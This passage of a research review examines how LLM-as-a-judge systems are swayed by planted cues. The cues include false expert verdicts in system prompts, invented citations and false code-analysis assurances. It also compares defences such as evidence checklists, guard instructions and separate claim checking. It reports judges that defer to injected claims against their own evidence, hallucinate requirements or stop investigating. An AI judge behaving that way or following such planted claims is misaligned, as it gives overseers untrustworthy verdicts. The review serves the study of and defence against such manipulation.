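| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

The locks made the judges less accurate and roughly doubled the effect of order in most cases. The evidence lock reduced agreement compared with the structured protocol, by 4.3 points for Claude (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). Asking for evidence in a single call did no harm, but didn't clearly reduce the effect of order.

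Singh suggests that the notes leave out distinctions that the final call can't recover. An exploratory check supports this. Another model compared Claude's explanations with people's stated reasons, and by its count Claude identified the decisive criterion 73% of the time under the standard protocol and 65% with the evidence lock.

Some of the loss may come from ties instead. The judges could declare a tie, but the human labels include no ties, so every tie counts as a disagreement. The paper doesn't report how often each protocol produced ties. Both models also ran with some randomness, so an extra call adds another chance for the verdict to differ between the two orders.

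These results show that a stricter lock can reduce accuracy and leave a judge more sensitive to a cue such as order. They don't contradict the finding that Proof-Before-Preference resists labels, because Singh tested no source labels and the summaries remain visible throughout Proof-Before-Preference. Singh recommends including the original answers as well as the notes in the final call.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the lock. Singh combines it with an extra call and the removal of the answers. Proof-Before-Preference adds quotations, numerical scores, separate turns and a ban on early verdicts. Its improvement over criterion-guided reasoning could come from any of these additions, and Tapwal and colleagues had no condition with the same quotations but no lock. For example, a judge that must score two equally good summaries from 0 to 5 on four criteria may well give them equal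 totals, even if it can edit its notes.

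## Does it protect a judge that can gather its own evidence?

In the most direct test, evidence-first prompting did little to protect a judge that could gather its own evidence. When Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict, it abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts. A checklist that required it to cite evidence lowered this to 16%, while a one-line guard instruction lowered it to 5%. The checklist also stopped the judge from correcting many of its mistakes, so it may have done more harm than good.

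### What a judge with tools can check

A judge that only reads text may lack information it needs for a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges with tools, gives two examples: the state of the agent's environment, such as the result of running its code, and facts the judge doesn't know. A judge with tools can look for both before it decides.

Tools improve verdicts when nothing in the prompt is misleading. On *AJ-Bench*, they raised the F1 score from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek V3.2.

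Brown and colleagues used records from five datasets:

- AJ-Bench Filesystem: the agent reorganises or edits files, and the judge can inspect the folders.
- AJ-Bench Postgres: the agent changes a database, and the judge can query it.
- AJ-Bench Deep Search: the agent answers a research question with links, and the judge can search the web and open pages.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0: the agent completes a task on the command line, and the judge can run commands in the same environment.
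- SWE-Bench Verified: the agent fixes a reported bug in a real software project, and the judge can run the code.

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each judged about 980 records, three times with the cue and three times without it, and the majority of each set of three runs decided the verdict. A thorough judge typically made 10 to 30 tool calls.

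### How often did the cue overturn a correct verdict?

The cue was a note in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. The note claimed that a senior domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and was confident either that it met all the requirements or that it left some unmet. It always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without the note, so it was true only when that verdict was wrong.

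These are the harmful flip rates, in percent:

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3 235B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 48 | 26 | 77 | 48 |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 40 | 10 | 57 | 29 |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 36 | 27 | 14 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 18 | 33 | 14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 37 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Average of the five | 40 | 17 | 38 | 27 |

The paper's main figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus 4.7. Some individual results are higher, such as 77% for Qwen3 on Postgres, but that figure is based on only 47 correct verdicts, while each SWE-Bench figure is based on more than 350.

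On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than a false report of success. On Postgres, false reports of failure overturned 61% and false reports of success overturned 34%. On Deep Search, the figures were 53% and 14%. The pattern was reversed on SWE-Bench Verified, at 21% and 36%.

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, but it was also the most easily misled by it. Without the note, Opus judged 76.3% of the records correctly, compared with 74.7% for Sonnet 4.6. When the note appeared only on records where it was false, accuracy fell to 47.0% for Opus and 66.8% for Sonnet. When the note appeared on every record, it also corrected some mistakes. Opus recovered only to 62.3%, while Sonnet reached 75.1%, about the same as without the note.

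Another possible explanation for Sonnet's stability on SWE-Bench is that it favoured its own model's work. Brown and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as the agent for both SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, so Sonnet was judging its own model's output on those datasets.

### What makes a cue stronger?

The weak version of the note, from someone who "only skimmed this quickly", said that the agent "might not have fully completed the task". It still overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across the judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of the 11% may be ordinary variation between runs, although taking the majority verdict from three runs should reduce this.

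Brown and colleagues then varied the note's wording and position, using only Sonnet 4.6 and only failed runs. The judge marked each of seven or nine types of error as present or absent, while the note claimed that they were present. The researchers measured the share of previously unmarked errors that the judge added because of the note. For example, if it marked two of seven errors without the note and five with it, it added three of a possible five, or 60%.

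| What varied | Share of remaining errors that the judge added |
|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Domain expert 80%, reviewer 69%, no named source 62%, automated checker 54%, another language-model judge 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" 62%, "likely" 41%, "appearing to" 35%, "possibly" 22% |
| Position | System prompt 77%, user message at the end 66%, assistant message at the end 43% |
| Request | States that the errors are present 65%, asks the judge to verify them 22% |

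The test measures how readily the judge accepts a claim, not whether the errors the judge adds are real. Still, anyone who has to pass an earlier review to a judge could, as a precaution, present its findings as claims to verify instead of established facts. In the last row, this cut their effect on Sonnet by about two-thirds.

### Does more investigation help?

For the two Claude judges, harmful flips were more common in runs with more turns. The judges chose how long to continue, so this doesn't prove that investigating longer makes a judge more susceptible. Difficult records may take more turns and also be easier to misjudge. A judge whose findings contradict the expert may also run extra checks to reconcile the two.

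*AJ-Bench* varied the turn limit for DeepSeek V3.2, with no misleading cue. The model's verdicts improved as the limit rose, especially when the limit was low. Extra turns can therefore help a judge find relevant facts, but the Claude results give no evidence that extra turns help it resist a false verdict in its prompt.

### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing the judge's runs with and without the note:

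- Over-trust: the judge investigates much as before and finds evidence for the right verdict, but changes its verdict to match the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invents a fact or a requirement to justify the change.
- Under-investigation: the judge searches less well than before and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

One example of over-trust comes from a database migration in which the agent had to insert 200 customer records into a table. Without a note, the judge, Sonnet 4.6, counted the rows, checked their ID numbers, compared individual records with the source data and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With a note claiming that the agent had failed, the judge ran the same kinds of checks and then recounted the records. It concluded that the database evidence "strongly indicates" success, but then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence,"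 and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7.

The judge cited accurate evidence for every requirement it had checked. It also listed the expert's claim as evidence, while pointing out that the claim contradicted the database. This evidence would satisfy a rule requiring citations unless the rule also excluded the note containing the expert's claim as a source.

Over-trust can be less obvious. In a Deep Search task, the agent identified a museum instrument as a "huqin", while the museum called it an "erhu", which is a type of huqin. Both runs of the judge found this in the same sources. The judge passed the answer without the note because it considered the name close enough, but with the note it called the identification "factually incorrect" and failed the answer. This example is weaker than the migration example because one of the three runs without the note also failed the answer.

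In a case of hallucination, an agent had correctly sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed this but failed the work because it decided that the official check probably looked in another directory. In a case of under-investigation, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 employees. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying the work had succeeded, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and gave a rating of 95%.

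To classify the flips, the researchers had three models compare each pair of runs and vote. The flips came from ratings of qualities such as completeness as well as pass-or-fail verdicts. The results were:

| Judge | Over-trust | Other two types |
|---|---|---|
| The two Claude models | 67–75% | About 11% under-investigation, the rest hallucination |
| Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B | Lower | Larger shares of both |

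The models' votes probably overstate how common hallucination is. Three people independently classified 97 flips in pass-or-fail verdicts. By majority vote, they labelled 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models had labelled 26 of the 97 (27%) as hallucination. The people agreed with each other fairly well, and over-trust was the most common label among both the people and the models.

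In the migration case, the judge had only a weak reason to trust the expert who had supposedly checked the work, because it could check the requirements directly and named nothing that the expert might have found. Such trust might otherwise be reasonable, since the judge doesn't know that the note is false and the expert might have seen something it missed. Brown and colleagues argue that a judge should treat an earlier verdict as a claim to investigate, and accept it only when the judge's own findings support it.

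### The checklist against three other defences

The researchers tested four defences on Sonnet 4.6, using the note in the system prompt and all five datasets:

- The cite-evidence checklist requires an observation in support of every requirement.
- The guard instruction is a single line warning against any earlier review or stated outcome.
- The learned skill is about a page of advice on judging, drawn from the judge's past runs.
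- The second-pass audit checks each "fail" verdict in a separate call without tools, and overturns it if the judge cited no specific failure that it had observed.

The table gives the reported flip rates. The last column is this report's own estimate of the change in accuracy, in percentage points. It applies those rates to a judge that is right 74.7% of the time without the note, as Sonnet was.

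| Defence | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Estimated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −5.9 |
| Cite-evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.1 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | −0.7 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −2.7 |
| Second-pass audit | 16% | 29% | −4.6 |

With the checklist, for example, 16% of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong, and 19% of its wrong verdicts become correct. Because 74.7% of its verdicts were correct to begin with, it loses 11.95 points of accuracy and gains 4.81. The net loss is about 7.1 points, which is larger than the loss with no defence.

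The checklist is better than no defence only if the judge starts out right more than about 85% of the time. Below that, it prevents more corrections than mistakes. For the guard instruction, the threshold is about 58%.

These estimates assume that the defences don't affect accuracy when there is no note. They also apply only when the note always contradicts the judge. A real reviewer would often agree with the judge, and the balance of harm and benefit would depend on how often the reviewer was right.

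The starting rates of 18% for harmful flips and 30% for helpful ones also don't match the main experiment, where Sonnet's counts give 11% (78 of 731) and 33% (81 of 247). On those counts, the note did almost no net harm even without a defence. The test of defences may have used a different sample or weighted the datasets differently.

The table gives no margins of error. If the test used the same records as the main experiment, harmful flips fell by about 15 verdicts out of 731 under the checklist, which could be chance. Helpful flips fell by about 27 out of 247, which is harder to attribute to chance.

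However, not all helpful flips are worth keeping. Again using the models' votes, Brown and colleagues attributed 29% of the helpful flips across the four judges to over-trust, where the judge simply accepted a note that happened to be true. They attributed another 38% to the judge reinterpreting evidence it already had, and only 33% to better investigation.

In one such case, an agent claimed that a film appeared on a director's published list of favourites. The website blocked the judge, which treated the claim as true and passed the answer. After reading a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page, which didn't list the film, and correctly failed the answer. A good defence would preserve such corrections, but the reported flip rates don't show how many each defence removed.

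### Why did the checklist do so little?

Requiring a judge to cite evidence helps most when it would otherwise decide without looking at any. Sonnet already looked at the evidence, and its main problem was over-trust, where the note affects how the judge weighs what it found. The checklist leaves the note in view while the judge weighs the evidence.

Under the checklist's rule, the judge may pass the work only if every requirement has support, but it also doesn't have to pass work that meets this condition. In the migration case, the judge could have found support for every requirement and still failed the work without breaking the rule. A program that turned the completed checklist into a verdict would have prevented this.

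A program wouldn't have prevented the subtler cases, because the judge decides whether each requirement has support. In one Filesystem task, Sonnet confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files to new folders and called their placement "mostly reasonable", but then decided that the agent hadn't met the requirement to categorise them correctly. The judge also works out the requirements for itself, so it can add one that isn't in the task. In another task, the agent had to write three distinct text-editing macros, and the judge lowered the agent's rating because two of them weren't "meaningful", which the task didn't require.

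The checklist's default answer may have added to the problem, because the work fails if any requirement is unverified. On most of the datasets, the most damaging false notes also claimed failure, so a judge that was unsure would default to the same wrong answer as the note. Separate checklist results for the two kinds of note would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them.

The second-pass audit targeted verdicts that cited no observed failure, such as the one on the migration. It had little effect, perhaps because the judge usually cited something specific, even if trivial or irrelevant. The audit also didn't cover "pass" verdicts, so it couldn't catch bad work that the judge had passed because of the note.

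The learned skill allows a rough comparison of evidence requirements and warnings. Like the checklist, it tells the judge to match each requirement to something it has observed, but it also tells the judge to ignore claims that an expert has already reviewed the work. Harmful flips were 16% with the checklist, 8% with the learned skill and 5% with the guard instruction alone. This suggests that most of the skill's protection came from the warning, though the skill differs from the checklist in other ways too. The result also strengthens the doubt about the code-smell experiment, where Fahad and colleagues combined a checklist with a warning and couldn't separate their effects.

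### How far does the result apply?

The comparison between the checklist and the guard instruction favours the guard because the researchers wrote it knowing that the cue would be a claim about an earlier verdict. They expect a more general defence to do worse. A warning about earlier reviews might do nothing against an irrelevant filename or a confident writing style. The checklist doesn't depend on naming the cue, so it could still help against cues nobody anticipated, but the experiment didn't test this.

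The researchers also tested the defences only on Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest average harmful flip rate of the four judges. The checklist might help more with Qwen3 or GPT-OSS, which under-investigated more often, because it would make them look for evidence on every requirement.

An experiment on a different model, without tools, gives a similar result for labels. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 check 219 messages from a system that monitors whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. They included a wrong label in the prompt as if it came from an earlier evaluation, then tried adding two instructions. One, a light form of evidence-first prompting, asked the judge to assess each criterion separately with evidence from the text and to decide from that analysis alone. The other told it to disregard earlier scores.

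GPT-4.1 changed 10.2% of its correct verdicts to the wrong label with the ordinary prompt, 13.4% with the evidence instruction and 4.3% with the warning. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 5.5 with the evidence instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy didn't fall with the warning, an advantage of 7.8 points over the ordinary prompt (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.7).

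The warning was no better than the ordinary prompt when GPT-4.1 had to give a numerical score. Kapetanovic and colleagues had it rate a summary from 0 to 5, with or without a low score from a supposed earlier evaluation. Seeing the low score reduced the average rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the evidence instruction. The test used only one summary, and the model had to give its score before its explanation.

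## What happens when the evidence itself is false?

Evidence-first prompting relies on the evidence given to the judge being true. When it is false, a judge can cite it accurately, reason from it correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In a large experiment on code review, false assurances that a safety check existed led several models to miss vulnerabilities, although the prompt told every model to cite lines of code before its verdict. Telling the models to check the assurances didn't reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate call worked better, but the benefit was clear for only one of two models.

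### Fake citations

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early example. Six judges compared 150 pairs of answers before and after a language model added an invented reference to one answer in each pair. The judges changed between 13.5% and 33.8% of their verdicts when the reference was added, compared with 7.5% to 14.4% on repeated runs without it. The effect was large for ChatGPT (33.8% against 9.4%) and negligible for GPT-4-Turbo (15.4% against 14.4%). Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did.

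Ye and colleagues describe judges that openly favoured an answer because it contained citations. This is a problem for evidence-first prompting, because a judge can quote a fake citation as its evidence and a text search will still find the quotation in the answer.

Those judges are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They had a language model add invented citations to the wrong answer and make the right one sound casual. One wrong answer, for example, credited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." with the finding that phones die if charged past 100%. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer:

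| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about citations | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The experiment has no baseline without the citations, so some of these errors may have other causes. But a companion test suggests that the citations caused many of the errors. In that test, no answers had citations, and the same judges were right at least 92% of the time, even though the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant.

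The warning's results are harder to interpret. The warning, that fake citations don't make an answer correct and that a casual answer may still be right, described exactly how the researchers had altered the pairs. The answer with citations was always the wrong one, so a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting it every time. The experiment didn't include pairs that would have shown whether a judge was doing this.

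In the self-critique condition, the judge reviewed its own verdict for bias and then decided again. This corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. In its review, the judge typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still recorded the verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A judge can therefore notice that its evidence is false without changing a verdict based on it. Yin and colleagues did not test an evidence-first prompt, because they told the judges not to explain their choices.

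Citations don't always make a claim more persuasive. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) paired true and false claims with real and invented citations, and had seven models respond to one claim at a time rather than compare answers. An invented citation raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, it lowered the error rate of three models and raised that of three others. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims for six of the seven models, so the presence of a citation may matter more than whether it is genuine.

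### True and false notes about the same code

A judge without tools can't easily check a citation to an outside paper. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied false evidence that a model could check by reading the material in front of it. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, each reviewing one function and ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

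The researchers built a static analyser that examines one function at a time. It lists risky operations, such as reading from an array or freeing memory, and writes two kinds of note about them. An assurance, labelled "holds here", describes a condition guaranteed to hold whenever the program reaches the operation. A concern describes something the function doesn't guarantee, such as an upper limit on an array index.

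The main set contained 187 pairs, or 374 functions. The researchers varied only the notes:

| Notes | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Every note from the analyser, all true | 374 |
| True notes about the operations affected by the fix | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances that the missing check exists | 83, all vulnerable |
| False alarms that the check added by the fix is missing | 97, all patched |

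One false assurance was that the function checks `pps_id >= 0` at line 12, but line 12 contained only `return -1;`. A model could refute it by reading that line.

Even the ordinary prompt was a light form of evidence-first prompting, because it had the model reason step by step, cite line numbers and give the verdict last. It also described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so a model that accepted a false note was partly following the prompt. The model might have deferred less to the notes if the prompt hadn't called them exact.

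True notes barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for each of the two DeepSeek configurations that received them (95% confidence interval for deepseek-chat, −3 to 7). Showing only the notes about the affected operations raised it by 6 and 4 points, which could be chance. The models may have gained little because they could already read the code. In a preliminary exercise with Python programs, all 337 claims that deepseek-chat made about program structure were correct.

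### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao compared false assurances with true notes about the same operations to isolate the effect of truth. Deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with the true notes and 64% with the false assurances. Detection also fell significantly for four other models, by 19 percentage points for both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max.

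False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on the patched functions, and sometimes they raised it. deepseek-chat correctly called 79% of those functions safe with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes. The models' answers suggest why. After reading that a check was missing, a model typically examined the operation, found the check and dismissed the note as a false positive. If the note reported that a check was present, the model more often repeated the claim as fact and turned to another part of the function.

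Accuracy alone can hide this asymmetry. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will detect most vulnerabilities whatever the notes contain, and a false alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards the notes' own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

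asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

They calculated the first shift on vulnerable functions and the second on patched ones. A positive shift means verdicts moved towards the false claim, and a negative shift means they moved away.

If we ignore a few replies without a verdict, deepseek-chat called about 25% of vulnerable functions safe with true notes and 36% with false assurances, an assurance shift of about +0.11. It called about 33% of patched functions vulnerable with true notes and 21% with false alarms, an alarm shift of about −0.12. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift, 0.11 − (−0.12), or about +0.23.

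If both kinds of note changed only the model's willingness to flag, and by similar amounts, the asymmetry would be about zero. It averaged +0.13 over the first four configurations, but Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing those results. They then wrote down their hypothesis and analysis plan before running seven new models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 across these models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of them. No outside body recorded the date of the plan, so readers have only the researchers' word that it came first.

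The measure reduces the effect of a model's starting point but doesn't remove it. Among the new models, kimi-k2.6 was the exception. It already called 79% of functions vulnerable when the notes were true, and neither kind of false note changed that rate much.

### Could the models have caught the false assurances?

Most of the models disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. For example, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances. One exception was qwen-plus, which disputed 36% of false alarms and 45% of false assurances. False assurances also didn't mislead qwen-plus on the main set.

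False assurances might be harder to refute, since the model has to establish that a check is missing instead of finding one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the claims in a separate call and asking it to check each one. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually identify a false assurance when asked. The gap was wider when counted by function. Across 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the patched ones.

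In the same test, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted only 2% of true assurances but 45% of true concerns. Its good results with false alarms may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject alarms as well as careful checking.

A false assurance seems to give the model a reason not to look for evidence, though Liu and Gao offer this only as an interpretation of the answers. The over-trust that Brown and colleagues found set in later, after the judge had gathered the right evidence.

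### Eight ways to present the notes

Using a checklist worked badly in a preliminary study of 30 pairs of functions. deepseek-chat judged both versions of the function correctly in 10 pairs with no notes and in 11 with true notes. When the researchers turned the same notes into a checklist for the model to work through, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. The sample is small, but it shows how a checklist of accurate items can lead a model to call code safe when the problem isn't on the list.

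In the main experiment, the researchers tried eight other presentations with deepseek-chat. They tested the first four in the table on the main set and the last four on a separate development set of 237 pairs. The last column shows how detection under false assurances changed relative to the ordinary presentation.

| Presentation | What changes | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the code | The model must treat each note as unverified and quote the relevant code before relying on it | +11 |
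| Concerns only | The prompt omits the assurances | No effect |
| Claims to verify | The prompt presents each assurance as a report for the model to verify | +18 |
| Source lines | The prompt prints the text of every line that a note cites | No effect |
| Check and withhold | A separate call checks the notes, and the audit never sees the refuted ones | +6 |
| Check and show | A separate call checks the notes, and the audit sees which ones the code contradicts | +13 |
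| Own view first | The model audits the function without notes, then reconsiders with them | +5 |
| Own view first, with checked notes | The model does the same, but reconsiders with the notes from "check and show" | +6 |

The instruction to quote the code is the closest to evidence-first prompting. Its 11-point gain could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.15), and Liu and Gao didn't test it again, so it's unclear whether quoting helps. The instruction may also have been weaker than it sounds, because the printed prompt still described the analysis as exact.

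Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to work much better. Detection rose from 64% to 82% (corrected p = 0.001), but the researchers had picked this presentation because it did best on those same functions. When they tried it on 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance (p = 0.30). False assurances also did less harm on the new pairs, so there was less lost detection to recover.

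This failure is a reason for caution about the other experiments on evidence-first prompts. If researchers test many versions of a prompt on the same small test set, the best one will usually look better than it is. A low p-value doesn't fully protect against this.

Printing the cited source lines had no effect, even when a line plainly contradicted the note beside it. Having the right evidence in the prompt wasn't enough if nothing made the model compare it with the claim. Removing the assurances didn't help either, and when the notes about the affected operations were true, it lowered detection by 10 points because the true assurances had been useful.

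Asking the model to commit to a view first makes it gather evidence before the cue appears. The model audited the function without notes and gave a verdict. It then saw the notes, with a warning that the tool is sometimes wrong, and had to quote the code that confirmed or contradicted each relevant note. The prompt told it to keep its first verdict unless a confirmed note gave a concrete reason to change. This was the only way of presenting the notes that made true ones measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model saw all of them (p = 0.023). It did little against false assurances, and the researchers didn't test it on new data.

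### Checking each claim separately

"Check and show" did best on the development set, so Liu and Gao chose it for a final test on 300 unseen pairs. It works in two calls:

1. The first call contains the function and a numbered list of the analyser's claims. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the code that decides it.
2. The second call is the audit. It includes the confirmed notes, marks the unclear ones and lists the refuted ones under a heading that tells the model not to rely on them.

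With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, a gain of 12 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19, p = 0.002). Its accuracy with true notes about the affected operations didn't change. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances (p = 0.13) and fell by 5 points with true notes. Both of these changes could be due to chance.

The first call resembles evidence-first prompting because it requires a quotation for every claim, but its answer format puts the decision on each claim before the quotation. Neither model used extended reasoning, so the quotation probably didn't produce the decision. The benefit more likely comes from asking a narrow question about each claim, separately from whether the function is safe.

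Showing the refuted claims also seemed to work better than withholding them, though the researchers compared each version only with the ordinary presentation. One reason may be that a refuted assurance reveals a missing check at a particular operation, which is close to naming the vulnerability. This could explain why the gain of 12 points was larger than the harm from false assurances, which had lowered deepseek-chat's detection on the same test set by only 6 points compared with true notes.

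False assurances appeared only on vulnerable functions. A model could therefore have done very well by calling a function vulnerable whenever a claim about it was refuted. For the same reason, the test can't measure how often refuted claims about sound code would cause false alarms. Checking claims separately also doubles the number of calls, although the checking replies are short.

These results depend on claims that a model can check by reading a short function. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes to be refutable, and they point out that a real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot.

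### Knowing which source is reliable without using it

When the material can't settle a claim, a judge has to decide how much to trust the source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models do this in 500 fictional scenarios. In one, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. According to the scenario, one source was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, which is no better than guessing.

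The researchers asked two questions in separate calls: which source has the better record, and which location has better support? They then swapped the records and asked again. A model that relies on the records should switch to the other location. The swap effect is:

P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

An effect of 100 percentage points means that the choice always followed the better record, and an effect of zero means that swapping the records made no overall difference. The researchers tested 13 models. These are results for seven of them on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

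| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could identify the more reliable source almost perfectly, but they ranged from ignoring that knowledge to using it fully. A model acting as a judge could therefore correctly cite a source's poor record in its evidence notes and still ignore that record in its verdict.

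The scenarios have no official right answer, so the swap effect measures influence rather than accuracy. Still, the rest of the evidence was balanced, so ignoring the only difference between the sources is hard to defend. Some models responded to less relevant features instead. In a related test, changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points.

### Does a structured record of the evidence help?

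Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the information they already had. They added one of four texts just before the question:

- Sham: structured material that has no bearing on the question and is about as long as the ledger.
- Restatement: the relevant facts about the sources and reports, repeated in prose.
- Ledger: the same facts, organised by source and by how the pieces of evidence are related.
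- Ledger with rule: the ledger plus a general principle for weighing evidence.

The principle told the model to consider each source's record, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports share an origin, and when events happened. It also warned against letting the order of the text decide. The table gives the swap effect in percentage points across all 500 scenarios:

| Model | Original | Sham | Restatement | Ledger | Ledger with rule |
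|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, repeating the facts near the question increased their influence, but organising them into a ledger made no clear further difference. Adding an explicit rule for turning the ledger into a verdict had the largest effect. This suggests that evidence notes may need such a rule, although the researchers didn't test the rule without the ledger. The rule also named source reliability directly, so the increase partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

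The sham text matters most for the results on order. In the original prompt, the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 41.8 points. The ledger reduced this shift to 2.1 points, but the sham text alone reduced it to 16.0, about two-thirds of the ledger's reduction. Without the sham text as a control, the whole improvement would look like a benefit of structured evidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, the sham text raised the shift from 16.7 to 34.9 points. The tests of Evidence-Guided Debiasing Prompting and Proof-Before-Preference had no such control.

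The smallest model never used the sources' records, but the rule changed how it treated reports with a shared origin. Replacing a shared origin with separate ones shifted its choices by 36.2 points with the ledger alone and by 58.2 points with the rule. The same prompt can therefore make a model rely more on one kind of evidence while it still doesn't use another.

The researchers wrote the ledgers themselves, and every entry was accurate and complete. A judge that has to write its own ledger could leave out a source's past errors, and the rule would then have no errors to apply to.

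## Does citing evidence first change accuracy when nothing misleads the model?

In most tests without a misleading cue, telling a model to find its evidence first changed accuracy by only a point or two, in either direction. A few gains were larger, but one came from a weak model that abstained more often, and the others came from experiments that changed several things at once.

Even a small loss of accuracy on items without a misleading cue can matter, because many items have none. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 2 points on these items and raises it by 10 points on items with a cue. It improves overall accuracy only if more than one item in six contains a cue.

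### Fact verification

Kim and colleagues tested three small models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Each item had a claim and eight candidate sentences, most or all of them distractors. The model had to label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and list the sentences it relied on. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 500 claims, with about a third for each label.

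The neutral prompt told the model to verify the claim using the sentences. The evidence-first prompt told it to identify the smallest set of relevant sentences and then decide. Both prompts required sentence numbers, so the model had to cite evidence under the neutral prompt too. The label came first in every reply, so the experiment tests the effect of telling the model to look for evidence first, not the effect of writing the evidence first.

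The researchers used three measures besides label accuracy:

- Evidence F1 measures the overlap between the sentences the model selects and the correct ones. If one sentence is correct and the model selects it along with a distractor, the score is 0.67.
- The joint score is the share of claims for which the label is right and the selected evidence overlaps enough with the correct sentences.
- Distractor leakage is the share of selected sentences that are not correct evidence.

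The table shows the results in percent, first with the neutral prompt and then with the evidence-first prompt. The change in evidence F1 is in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Label accuracy | Change in evidence F1 | Joint score | Distractor leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 44.0 → 53.0 | +2.6 (0.7 to 4.6) | 3.6 → 2.2 | 90.9 → 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 → 90.2 | −2.4 (−4.1 to −0.5) | 91.0 → 89.4 | 2.2 → 1.0 |
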